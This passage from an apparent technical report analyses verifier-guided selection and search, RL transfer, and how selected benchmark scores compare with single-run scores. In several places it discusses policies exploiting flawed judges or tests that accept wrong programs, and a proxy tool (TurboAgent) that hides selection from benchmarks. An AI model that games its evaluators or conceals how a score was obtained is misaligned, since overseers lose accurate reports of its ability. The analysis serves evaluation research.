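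With reranking, the policy would have finished all four of the same paths. The verifier might still have chosen badly, but "160 − 40 = 120" would have been among its options.

### Search compared with best-of-8

Cinquin and colleagues compared best-of-8 with several kinds of search, using the same policy and verifier. One was beam search, which kept four solutions at each step and tried six continuations of each. Another was Monte Carlo tree search, which finishes many trial solutions, scores their endings, and makes more attempts from the early steps whose trials scored well.

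| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, best-of-8 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 1 |
| Best-of-8, last step | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Perfect verifier, 8 solutions | 79.8% | 1 |

Neither search did significantly worse than best-of-8, but neither did better, despite the extra computation. The average somewhat understates tree search's performance because of one set of science questions, on which it scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, though tree search would still use eleven times as many tokens.

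Coverage was seven points above all of these methods, so the policy often wrote a right answer that the verifier failed to put first. But the gap overstates how many good solutions the verifier missed, because about a third of it comes from three multiple-choice sets, where eight attempts can include the right letter by luck.

The main problem was that the verifier judged early steps poorly. Near the end of a solution, its scores correlated at about 0.5 with whether the final answer was right. Ten steps earlier, the correlation was about 0.37. Beam search uses early scores to decide what to discard, while best-of-8 selection by the last step's score doesn't use them. Giving a greedy search 20 candidates per step instead of six didn't help; accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%.

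The verifier was also more reliable on the two sets of problems it had trained on. These results come from a single pairing of models, both now old. Cinquin and colleagues expect the same result from other verifiers with the same weaknesses.

### More candidates, more chances for a wrong step to win

Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* why extra candidates may not help. The winner's curse applies here too, but at every step of the search.

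Suppose a verifier scores several candidates for the next step, where one can still lead to the right answer and the others are dead ends. The good candidate's true value is 2 points higher than theirs, and the verifier's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With one dead end, it outscores the good candidate 8% of the time. With three, a dead end gets the top score 18% of the time, and with fifteen, about 40%. A greedy search that faces three dead ends at each of ten steps stays on the good path to the end only 14% of the time.

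Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that a good step is among them. But if good steps are rare, most of the added candidates are dead ends, and the verifier might score one of them above the good step. A weak policy is therefore harder to rescue than a strong one when the verifier is noisy.

Joo and Klabjan say the danger grows with the length of the solution. Their proof assumes that the verifier's errors get no larger in later steps, so the risk at a single step needn't increase, but the chance of at least one fatal choice rises as steps are added. A wider beam reduces this risk without removing it. A beam of two loses the good path only if two dead ends outscore it, as they did with the tank.

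### Maximin search and its 17–35%

The calculation above treats errors as independent, but a verifier that overrates one solution will probably overrate others like it. Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, keeps the set of unfinished solutions with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of similarities),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of kept solutions, including each solution paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and B reflects how wrong the verifier might be. For two nearly identical solutions the square root is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is 1.41. With B at 1, two near-copies that scored 0.90 and 0.85 lose to an unrelated pair that scored 0.90 and 0.70. The penalty equals the largest total error the set could have if similar solutions have similar errors, so the method picks the set with the best worst case.

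Favoring diverse steps wouldn't have saved the answer in the tank problem. The two dead ends came from different first steps, so keeping both would have looked like a diverse choice.

Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improves on verifier-guided search by 17–35% on average. This is a relative gain, not a gain in percentage points, and the baseline is ordinary beam search with the same verifier and number of paths, not best-of-n. Small test sets have a large effect on the average. With one policy, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, which is about two more problems but enters the average as an 88% gain. The scores in their main table give average gains of 3% to 28%, depending on the policy and the budget, and some AIME scores in their text differ from those in the table.

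MATH-500 is a steadier guide. Both policies in this table are small models from 2024:

| Policy and number of paths | Best-of-n | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search equalled or beat best-of-n in all 16 comparisons across the four test sets, with an average gain of 1.4 points. The gain is much smaller than the headline figure, but it required no retraining of either model and added less than 1% to the running time of beam search.

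### Judging a step by what follows it

A search can also do better if the verifier considers later steps when it judges a step. The verifier in *GPRM* uses both the text that follows a step and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. Some steps look like mistakes until a later step uses them. In one of the paper's tests, a verifier put the first mistake in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them.

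In a search, the later steps don't exist yet, so the system must first complete each of the eight candidate steps into a full solution. It then keeps the best step and repeats the process for the next one. With the 4-billion-parameter verifier, this search averaged 55.0% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.0% for best-of-8. When the same verifier scored steps without the later steps, search averaged 48.6% and best-of-8 47.8%. Looking ahead therefore increased search's advantage over best-of-8 from 0.8 points to 5.0.

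Two things weaken this result. The search used about 1.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and *GPRM* doesn't report what best-of-n would score with that many tokens. Most of the gain also came from one set of 40 competition problems, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 63% to 85%. On the other five sets, the average gain was 1.7 points, and on two of them search did slightly worse. With each of the six other verifiers *GPRM* tested, search did worse than best-of-8.

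The lookahead makes this search more like best-of-n, since the verifier always receives a complete solution. Monte Carlo tree search has the same advantage, which may be why it ranked highest among the searches that Cinquin and colleagues tried. Chen, Wang and colleagues also ranked Monte Carlo tree search first at larger budgets, followed by beam search, best-of-n and majority voting. When time was short, best-of-n did better because it is simple and fast. Their graphs show the order more clearly than the margins. One of their two test sets was PRM800K, which also supplied some of their training data, and Cinquin and colleagues found process verifiers most reliable on familiar problems.

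A process verifier can sometimes help in a domain it wasn't trained on. Chen, Wang and colleagues also used one trained on mathematics to choose among eight programs written by a small coding model. The verifier raised accuracy on HumanEval+ from 81.1% to 86.0%, slightly more than one trained on code did. Training on mathematics helped much less with judging tool use. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifiers could choose the correct action over an incorrect one at 984 points in agents' runs. Three process verifiers trained on mathematics were right 51–53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and one trained on web browsing was right 49% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on tool use scored 79%.

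Li and colleagues then used various models to guide agents with n = 8. The models that did well on the test improved the agents most, and those that scored below 50% often made them worse. Before running a search, a developer can therefore learn a lot from a test that uses little compute. The test should use the same kind of task as the search and unfinished runs from the same policy, and it should check early and late steps separately.

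### Choosing each of an agent's commands

For agents, the choice between selecting steps and selecting whole runs is a more practical matter. Best-of-n over whole runs needs n separate copies of the environment, and a user has only one computer. In *turn-level best-of-n*, the policy proposes n commands at each turn, a verifier picks one, and the system executes only that one. The policy then sees the output and proposes the next n.

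Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two general-purpose models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, served as verifiers without special training. The table shows results averaged over both verifiers.

| Policy | One command per turn | Best of 4 per turn | Best of 8 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
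| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

The two policies improved for different reasons. Qwen3.6 submitted fewer wrong solutions, while K2-Horizon ran out of context less often. Runs also became 40–50% shorter, because the verifiers tended to select commands that edited or tested something over commands that only inspected files. Even so, each attempt used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary run. Bhandari and colleagues compared the method with single runs, not with choosing among several complete runs that used the same number of tokens, so their results don't establish that selecting at every turn is the better use of those tokens.

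Both verifiers can solve more than 80% of these tasks themselves, so some of the gain probably comes from knowledge the policies lack. A verifier that can do a task might steer a weaker agent through it one command at a time, even though the agent writes every command.

Bhandari and colleagues prove that turn-level selection can't lower the expected result if the chosen commands are, on average, at least as good as the policy's usual ones. The measure of a command is how often the policy would succeed if it continued alone from there. The average is over the situations that the guided runs reach, so good choices can make up for a few bad ones. The method isn't policy improvement in the sense used in this report, though the paper calls it policy improvement at inference time. The policy itself doesn't change, and without the verifier Qwen3.6 goes back to solving 47.5% of the tasks.

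### What a search conceals about the policy

Best-of-n can only submit an answer that the policy wrote unaided, so pass@1 is at least the selected score divided by n. Search effectively removes this minimum, because choosing among n options can make a result up to n times as likely at each step, and these factors multiply. The guided runs averaged about 34 turns, so with eight options at each turn, the limit for a whole run is 8^34, a number with 31 digits. The policy might therefore almost never produce the full sequence of commands alone, even though it wrote each one.

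Checking each step with a verifier changes the transcripts as well as the score. Bhandari and colleagues had a judge model look for 28 kinds of bad behaviour in runs on 36 hard tasks. The judge found Qwen3.6 repeating itself in a loop in 42% of runs when it worked alone, but in only about 25% when a verifier chose its commands. Failed runs also showed fewer kinds of bad behaviour with the verifier, an average of 6.8 compared with 8.9 without it. Someone who read only the runs with a verifier would therefore think Qwen3.6 more careful than it is.

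Keeping the rejected commands would only partly help. They show what the policy proposed at each turn, but only in situations that earlier selections had led to. If the verifier rejects a mistaken command at turn 5, the log doesn't show what the policy would have done at turn 6 if that command had run.

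## Whether the gains from selection pass into the policy

Developers can also train a model on the answers a verifier selects, hoping that the model will then do better without the verifier. To test this, they should turn selection off, sample new answers from the old and new policies, and compare pass@1 on tasks not used in training. If selection stays on, a higher score may come from better selection, and on training tasks it may come from memorised answers. The prompt, temperature and token limit must also be the same for both policies.

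The measured gain also depends on how answers are graded. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. When only right answers inside the required tags counted, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. But the share of answers with those tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, and accuracy changed much less when the tags were ignored. Most of the early gain came from putting answers inside the tags. The model's mathematics did improve later, with accuracy ignoring the tags rising from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further training steps.

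### Better choosing and better candidates

*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of improvement separately. Their system, VeriFine, trains an 8-billion-parameter driving model to explain and plan its manoeuvres. A judge model scores the outputs, training rewards high scores, and human experts help correct the judge between rounds.

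To test the judge, the researchers had a separate policy write six candidates for each of 401 driving scenes. People gave the final judge's choices an average of 78.6 out of 100, more than they gave the previous judge's. Every judge chose from the same candidates, so the difference came entirely from better choosing.

To test the policy, they scored its outputs on 2,772 held-out samples with a fixed evaluator. The average score rose from 60.6 before training to 67.3, 70.6 and 71.6 after successive rounds. Each round restarted from the same base model with the same training budget, so the later gains came from better judges and better-chosen training examples.

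The improvement is larger when measured by the judge that supplied the final reward, at 15.1 points compared with 11.1 from the fixed evaluator. Zhou and colleagues think this judge gives fairer credit to safe plans that differ from what the human driver did, but a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would also show a larger improvement on its scores. The planned paths barely changed, with the average distance from the driver's actual path falling from 2.14 to 2.12 metres.

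Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, varied the strength of the verifier instead. They took 28 programming problems that Qwen3-8B solves only some of the time, 27% on average. For each target problem, they trained two add-ons to the model. One wrote easier, related problems with tests, and the other learned by solving them. Training never used the target problem's own tests. The trained model then wrote eight programs for the target problem, and the researchers filtered them with each of seven verifiers, ranging from the full test suite to one that accepts everything.

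Without a filter, training raised accuracy by 35 points, which can only come from better candidates. With strong verifiers, the improvement was small even on the 19 easier problems, because good tests could already find the untrained model's correct programs. Comparing the two models only with strong tests would therefore have missed most of the improvement. On the nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time, training made almost no difference with any verifier.

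This experiment doesn't meet the last condition of the test. Each trained copy practised on problems written for one target and then attempted that target, so the result doesn't measure transfer to other tasks.

### Ways to train selection in

The simplest method is to sample many answers, keep those that pass the verifier and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B, using its own solutions that had correct final answers, and the model began to guess less. They also fine-tuned the same base model on solutions by DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The resulting model nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B's pass@1, so imitation alone can pass on most of the pass@1 gain from reinforcement learning once another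 model has been trained that way.

*Best-of-n distillation* trains the model so that a single answer follows the distribution that best-of-n would produce. If this works perfectly, taking the best of 4 from a policy distilled at n = 4 is the same as taking the best of 16 from the original. Repeated distillation with one verifier therefore moves the policy along that verifier's best-of-n curve, including any part where accuracy falls. With Judge C from the earlier example, one round at n = 8 would raise accuracy from 30% to 59%. A second round would be equivalent to n = 64 and lower accuracy to 35%, although the judge's scores would rise both times.

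Reinforcement learning uses wrong answers as well as right ones. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

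If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so this kind of training, like selection, works only on mixed pools. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries produces a mixed group of 16 only 1.6% of the time. Qu trained small models on artificial tasks that required combining several skills. Some models had mastered every skill separately but didn't improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for substantial gains.

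Training on one selected answer per problem may narrow the policy. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions to school mathematics problems, half written in words and half in code. Coverage fell only slightly when every problem came with both kinds of solution. With only one kind per problem, pass@1 kept rising, but coverage at large k rose and then dropped sharply. Forcing more variety in the first words of each answer recovered part of the loss, which suggests that training had suppressed the other solutions without erasing them. Best-of-n keeps one answer per problem, so a developer fine-tuning on its output might do better to keep several different correct answers.

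### The limit of training against a flawed verifier

When reinforcement learning penalises KL divergence from the original policy, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, every accepted answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every rejected answer gets a factor of 1. Accepted answers become more common, but their proportions relative to one another stay the same. As β approaches zero, rejected answers disappear, leaving the rejection-sampling distribution. Dorner and colleagues proved this limit.

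Take the earlier task on which a policy is right 20% of the time and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Programs that pass the tests | Programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 64% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 49.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 50% |

By the end, every program passes and half of them are wrong. Rejection sampling has the same 50% ceiling on this task.

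The proof covers the ideal solution on a single task. Dorner and colleagues conjecture only that real training might have the same ceiling on accuracy. A model uses the same weights for every task, so what it learns from tasks with good tests could correct its mistakes on tasks with bad ones and raise its accuracy above the ceiling.

Many developers also set β to exactly zero, as Yoshiyama and colleagues did. The theorem doesn't cover that case. With no penalty, any policy whose programs all pass is optimal, even one that writes only wrong programs the tests accept. Accuracy on the task above could then end anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on how training reaches an optimal policy.

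Wen and colleagues proved a more hopeful result about GRPO. If sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does, and the groups are large enough, the average update makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer. In practice, this improvement stopped early. After about 400 steps, almost all of the model's answers to most training questions were right, but on the typical question a judge model found faulty reasoning behind about 30% of the right answers. Once all the answers to a question pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO can no longer favor the ones with sound reasoning. The theorem would predict this kind of limit for someone who wants sound reasoning but can check only answers.

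### Base models that catch up at large k

If training only reweights the answers a model already gives, the base model should match the trained one by trying more often. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). As Wen and colleagues describe the results, trained models did better with few samples, but their base models' coverage rose faster as samples increased and eventually overtook that of the trained models. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already had all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training made these easier to sample while reducing the range of problems the models could solve.

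*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same pattern in newer models. The table shows coverage on 120 AIME problems.

| Samples per problem | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, trained | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 27.3% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
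| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

Some of the base models' successes at large k may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would reach 64% coverage with 1,024 samples. A model that narrowed the answer to 50 possibilities and guessed among them would reach 73% with 64 samples. A base model also varies its answers more than a trained one. In a separate run with 16 samples per problem, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 9.4 different final answers from the 4-billion-parameter base model and 8.0 from the trained one. Training that replaces guesses with reasoning could therefore lower coverage while making the model better at mathematics.

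To exclude lucky guesses, Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one sample had both a right answer and sound reasoning, a measure they call *CoT-Pass@K* (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). They compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The base model caught up on ordinary coverage, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 samples. Its lead was smaller on two easier sets of problems, and it showed no advantage on a set with many physics questions.

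This result depends on another verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model that judged the reasoning. If it wrongly approves 5% of faulty solutions, a problem with 20 lucky guesses has a 64% chance of counting as solved, which would favour the base model. Wrongly rejecting sound solutions would favour the trained model, because a base model with only one sound solution to a problem gets no credit for that problem if the solution is rejected. Wen and colleagues checked some cases by hand and agreed with the verifier's verdicts, but they don't give its error rates.

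Programming tasks avoid most of this difficulty because a random guess almost never passes a set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that a trained 7-billion-parameter model kept its lead in coverage over the model it started from, up to 1,024 samples, on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. But the starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, so it wasn't an ordinary base model.

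### Longer training and different tasks

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning broadened coverage, mostly where the base model started low. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues suggested that the earlier results came from experiments that stopped before the models really began to explore and trained on only one kind of problem. Wen and colleagues add that *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss of coverage.

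The number of training steps can't be the whole explanation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models for only 200 steps, and coverage rose on some tasks and fell on others. In mathematics, training usually raised pass@1 and lowered coverage at 1,024 samples. On BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen3-14B could rarely solve, training on mathematics raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage at 1,024 samples from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma-3-12B also gained coverage on BoxNet, although its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in coverage on CodeContests.

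Wider coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. Suppose a base model uses a certain strategy once in 2,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 20. On tasks that only this strategy can solve, coverage at 256 samples rises from 12% to nearly 100%. If the same training cuts another strategy from once in 20 attempts to once in 2,000, coverage on tasks that need that one falls from nearly 100% to 12%. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of strategy choice, that such reweighting can raise or lower a benchmark's coverage.

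They also looked directly for new strategies in 16 answers by each model to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's 16. Sixteen answers is a small sample for judging whether a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in it.

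Problems that a model seems to have learned to solve in training are often ones it could already solve if given more samples. Du and colleagues picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards when it took the most likely word at each step. They sampled the model from before training 64 times on each problem. It solved 23.5% of them with one sample, 91% with 16 and all 29 with 64. These were easy school problems, and Du and colleagues didn't check the reasoning behind each success. Even if all 29 successes were sound, up to about one such problem in ten could still be an exception, at 95% confidence.

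### Power sampling and borrowed tokens

If training only makes a model's most likely answers more common, there should be a way to get the same result without training. One such method, *power sampling*, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales. An answer that was 4 times as likely as another becomes 256 times as likely. Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so the algorithm repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing probabilities. It uses only the model's own probabilities, without a verifier.

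Zhang and colleagues report that Karan and Du, who proposed the method in 2025, got results close to reinforcement learning on MATH-500. In their own tests, it helped less:

| Model and problems | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
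| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling gave a small, steady gain on MATH-500 and no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning does more than make the base model's likely answers more likely. Its reward came from thousands of problems with known answers, so it could favour correct answers that the base model rarely produced. The test isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. With power sampling, 22.4% of AIME attempts ended without a final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling.

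They also measured how many of the trained model's token choices the base model needs to recover the gain. At each position in an answer, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. On the 120 AIME problems, this hybrid used the trained model's token about 4% of the time. Its pass@1 was 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one, so it kept 90.5% of the gain.

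A single word accounted for a good part of the gain. The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. The trained model also writes "Wait" much more often, but inserting the word by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%, so where the word appears seems to matter more than how often.

At 256 samples, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than either the base model or the trained one. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. The trained model's useful choices therefore don't seem to require the loss of variety that usually comes with them. But the trained model had to run at every step to supply its 4% of the tokens, about 250 in a typical answer, so the result doesn't show that the base model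 could have made those choices alone.

### How much transfers

The coverage table gives a rough measure of how much of the possible gain from selection passes into the policy. On these problems, one answer from the trained model was right about as often as a perfect verifier's choice among four answers from the base model would have been. For Qwen3-4B, the trained model scored 19.8% with one answer, and the base model would have scored 20.8% with the verifier choosing among four. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 28.3% and 27.3%.

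The share is smaller when measured against larger pools. For both models, the rise in pass@1 equals about 45% of the gain a perfect verifier would have achieved with 16 samples, and about 18% of the gain with 256. Some of the gain at 256 comes from lucky guesses, which are not worth transferring to the policy.

Successes that the policy already achieves fairly often are the most likely to transfer. Very rare successes mostly don't transfer, as the nine hardest problems in the self-play experiment and Qu's untaught combinations of skills show. Improvement on one kind of task doesn't guarantee improvement on another. After the same training on mathematics, the performance of Cheng and colleagues' two models moved in opposite directions on many non-mathematical tasks.

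To test whether training can add an ability, researchers could start with theorems that a base model fails to prove in 10,000 attempts, with Lean checking every proof so that guesses don't count. They should choose the theorems with one batch of attempts and measure the base model's success rate with another, because some failures in the first batch will be bad luck. Qu recommends also testing whether the model can carry out each required step separately and predicting the outcome before training begins.

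The researchers would then train the model on other theorems and sample it without a selector. If the base model fails all 10,000 fresh attempts at a theorem, its success rate is below 0.03%, at 95% confidence. A trained model that proves the theorem 5% of the time would be at least 160 times as likely to succeed. To test whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond what the model could learn by imitating selected answers, the researchers would fine-tune a second copy only on the base model's verified proofs of the training theorems.

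Testing whether the verifier's ceiling also applies to training requires a different experiment. Researchers could reward a model for passing a weak set of tests, then grade it on new tasks with a much stricter set. For comparison, they would apply rejection sampling to the original policy on the same new tasks, using equally weak tests to select answers. If the trained model's accuracy never exceeds that of rejection sampling, however long training lasts, the ceiling probably applies to training too. Higher accuracy would mean that the model has learned to avoid some of the mistakes that the weak tests accept.

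## What a published score obtained by selection leaves out

Most readers of a published score can't run experiments like these. They see one number, and some of the highest scores come from selection. LLM-as-a-Verifier, from July 2026, is a good example to analyze because Kwok and colleagues reported pass@1 and coverage along with the selected accuracy.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier on two benchmarks

The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the transcripts of two runs on the same task and scores each from 1 to 20, using the averaged grades described earlier. It does this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors. In a tournament, the system first compares each run with two others and then with the leaders of that round. It submits the run that the verifier preferred most strongly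 on average.

| | Terminal-Bench V2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per task | 5 by GPT-5.5 | 1 each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 |
| Pass@1 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Selected accuracy | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| Coverage | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Headroom recovered | 38% | 25% |

On Terminal-Bench, the gain of 3.4 points comes to three more tasks out of 89. A perfect verifier would have gained eight.

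The 76.1% in the SWE-bench result is the average pass@1 of Claude Opus 4.5, at 76.8%, and the other two models, at 75.8% each. A selector that always submitted Claude's patch would score 76.8%. The verifier scores 1.4 points higher, or seven more problems out of 500, but needs three runs and a round of checking. Measuring what selection adds to Claude Opus 4.5 itself would require drawing all three candidates from that model.

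### Selected scores beside single-run scores

Kwok and colleagues call 86.5% a new state of the art, ahead of leaderboard entries such as GPT-5.5 with different agent software (84.7%) and Claude Mythos (82.0%). Those systems didn't get five runs and the same verifier, so the ranking compares a model plus selection with models without it.

Comparing one model's selected score with another's single-run score can change which ranks higher. In April, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) released an earlier version of the method, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 81.8% to 86.4% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.5 scores 83.1% in single runs, slightly ahead of Claude. Claude's selected score is more than three points above that, but the two models are practically tied when selection is used for both.

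The July paper also compares GPT-5.3-Codex's best-of-5 score (71.2%) with single-run scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (62.9%). Without GPT-5.3-Codex's single-run score under the same conditions, a reader can't tell how much of its lead came from selection and how much from a better policy.

The benchmark also has only 89 tasks. If they are a random sample of similar tasks, a score of 86.5% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is larger than most of the differences between scores in the ranking. Comparing two selectors on the same runs is less noisy, because task difficulty affects both equally.

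A leaderboard can reasonably rank systems that use selection, such as best-of-5, if it labels them. But it relies on entrants to disclose the selection, because outsiders may be unable to detect it. Kwok and colleagues also built TurboAgent, a program that sits between a coding agent and the company that serves the model. For each request, it draws several candidates and passes on only the selected one. Neither the agent software nor the model has to change, and a benchmark connected to it receives one run per task, as it would from any other system.

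A reader also can't recover pass@1 by subtracting a typical gain from the published score. Zhang and Li studied 56 combinations of model, training method and task type, and the gain from best-of-64 varied enough that predicting how the combinations ranked by gain was a research problem. Their best predictor reached a rank correlation of 0.90, but it needed sampled answers from each model and the correct answers to the test questions. An earlier version, which they fitted only to mathematics, tended to rank programming models in the wrong order.

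### What AI companies have published

AI companies have published selected scores too. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it included a chart showing how accuracy rose with the number of parallel samples. One line showed coverage, and two lower lines showed methods that had to choose an answer without knowing the right one. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) warned that the coverage line "is not an actual evaluation result". Anthropic said that the released model didn't offer parallel sampling, so customers could expect only the single-run scores.

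Other products may have selection built in. Interconnects reported that OpenAI's o1 Pro appeared to search over parallel attempts. According to OpenAI employees, o3 used a learned verifier to choose answers, at least for code. If so, a customer who asks once receives a selected answer. Testing the product once per task then measures the product's accuracy, which is higher than the policy's pass@1 if the verifier chooses better than chance.

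### Five scores from the same runs

The choice of selector can matter more than the choice of model. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They trained it on agent runs whose steps people had marked correct or incorrect, first by imitating written analyses of those runs and then by reinforcement learning. To test it as a selector, they reused five runs per task by Claude Opus 4.6, which Kwok and colleagues had released in April.

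| What picked the run | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% |
| Nothing (a single run) | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 86.4% |
| Scout | 90.2% |

Every row uses the same policy and the same runs, yet the scores span more than nine points, and one selector did slightly worse than no selection. Someone who saw 80.9% and 90.2% in separate papers might well conclude that the second agent was better.

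Scout's result also depends on its training data, which consisted of other agents' runs on Terminal-Bench and several versions of SWE-bench. It may therefore have seen attempts at the same tasks on which it later chose among Claude's runs. Knowing how earlier agents failed a task is useful, and neither Claude nor a general-purpose judge had that information. On BixBench, a set of biology data-analysis tasks that Scout never saw in training, it raised accuracy only from 50.1% to 53.2%, even with 16 candidates to choose from. That smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much Scout would help on unfamiliar work.

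On SWE-bench Verified, Rahman and colleagues report a rise from 75.6%, the single-run score of Claude Opus 4.6, to 78.0%. But the April pool also contained runs by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 alone scores 76.8%. Measured from the best model in the pool, the gain is 1.2 points, half the reported rise.

### How many tasks test the selector

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, counted how many pools contained both passing and failing runs, which makes a selector's score much easier to interpret. They used another set of released runs, five on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on 3, so only the other 36 tasks tested the selector.

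Besides reading the transcript, the verifier replays each run's commands to reconstruct the files the agent left behind. It then divides the checking among several model roles. One role lists what the task requires, without access to the agent's own account. Others propose checks, run them and review the evidence. A fixed program combines the results to give each run one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted", and ranks the runs by verdict.

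| Selector | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed pools |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier with GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
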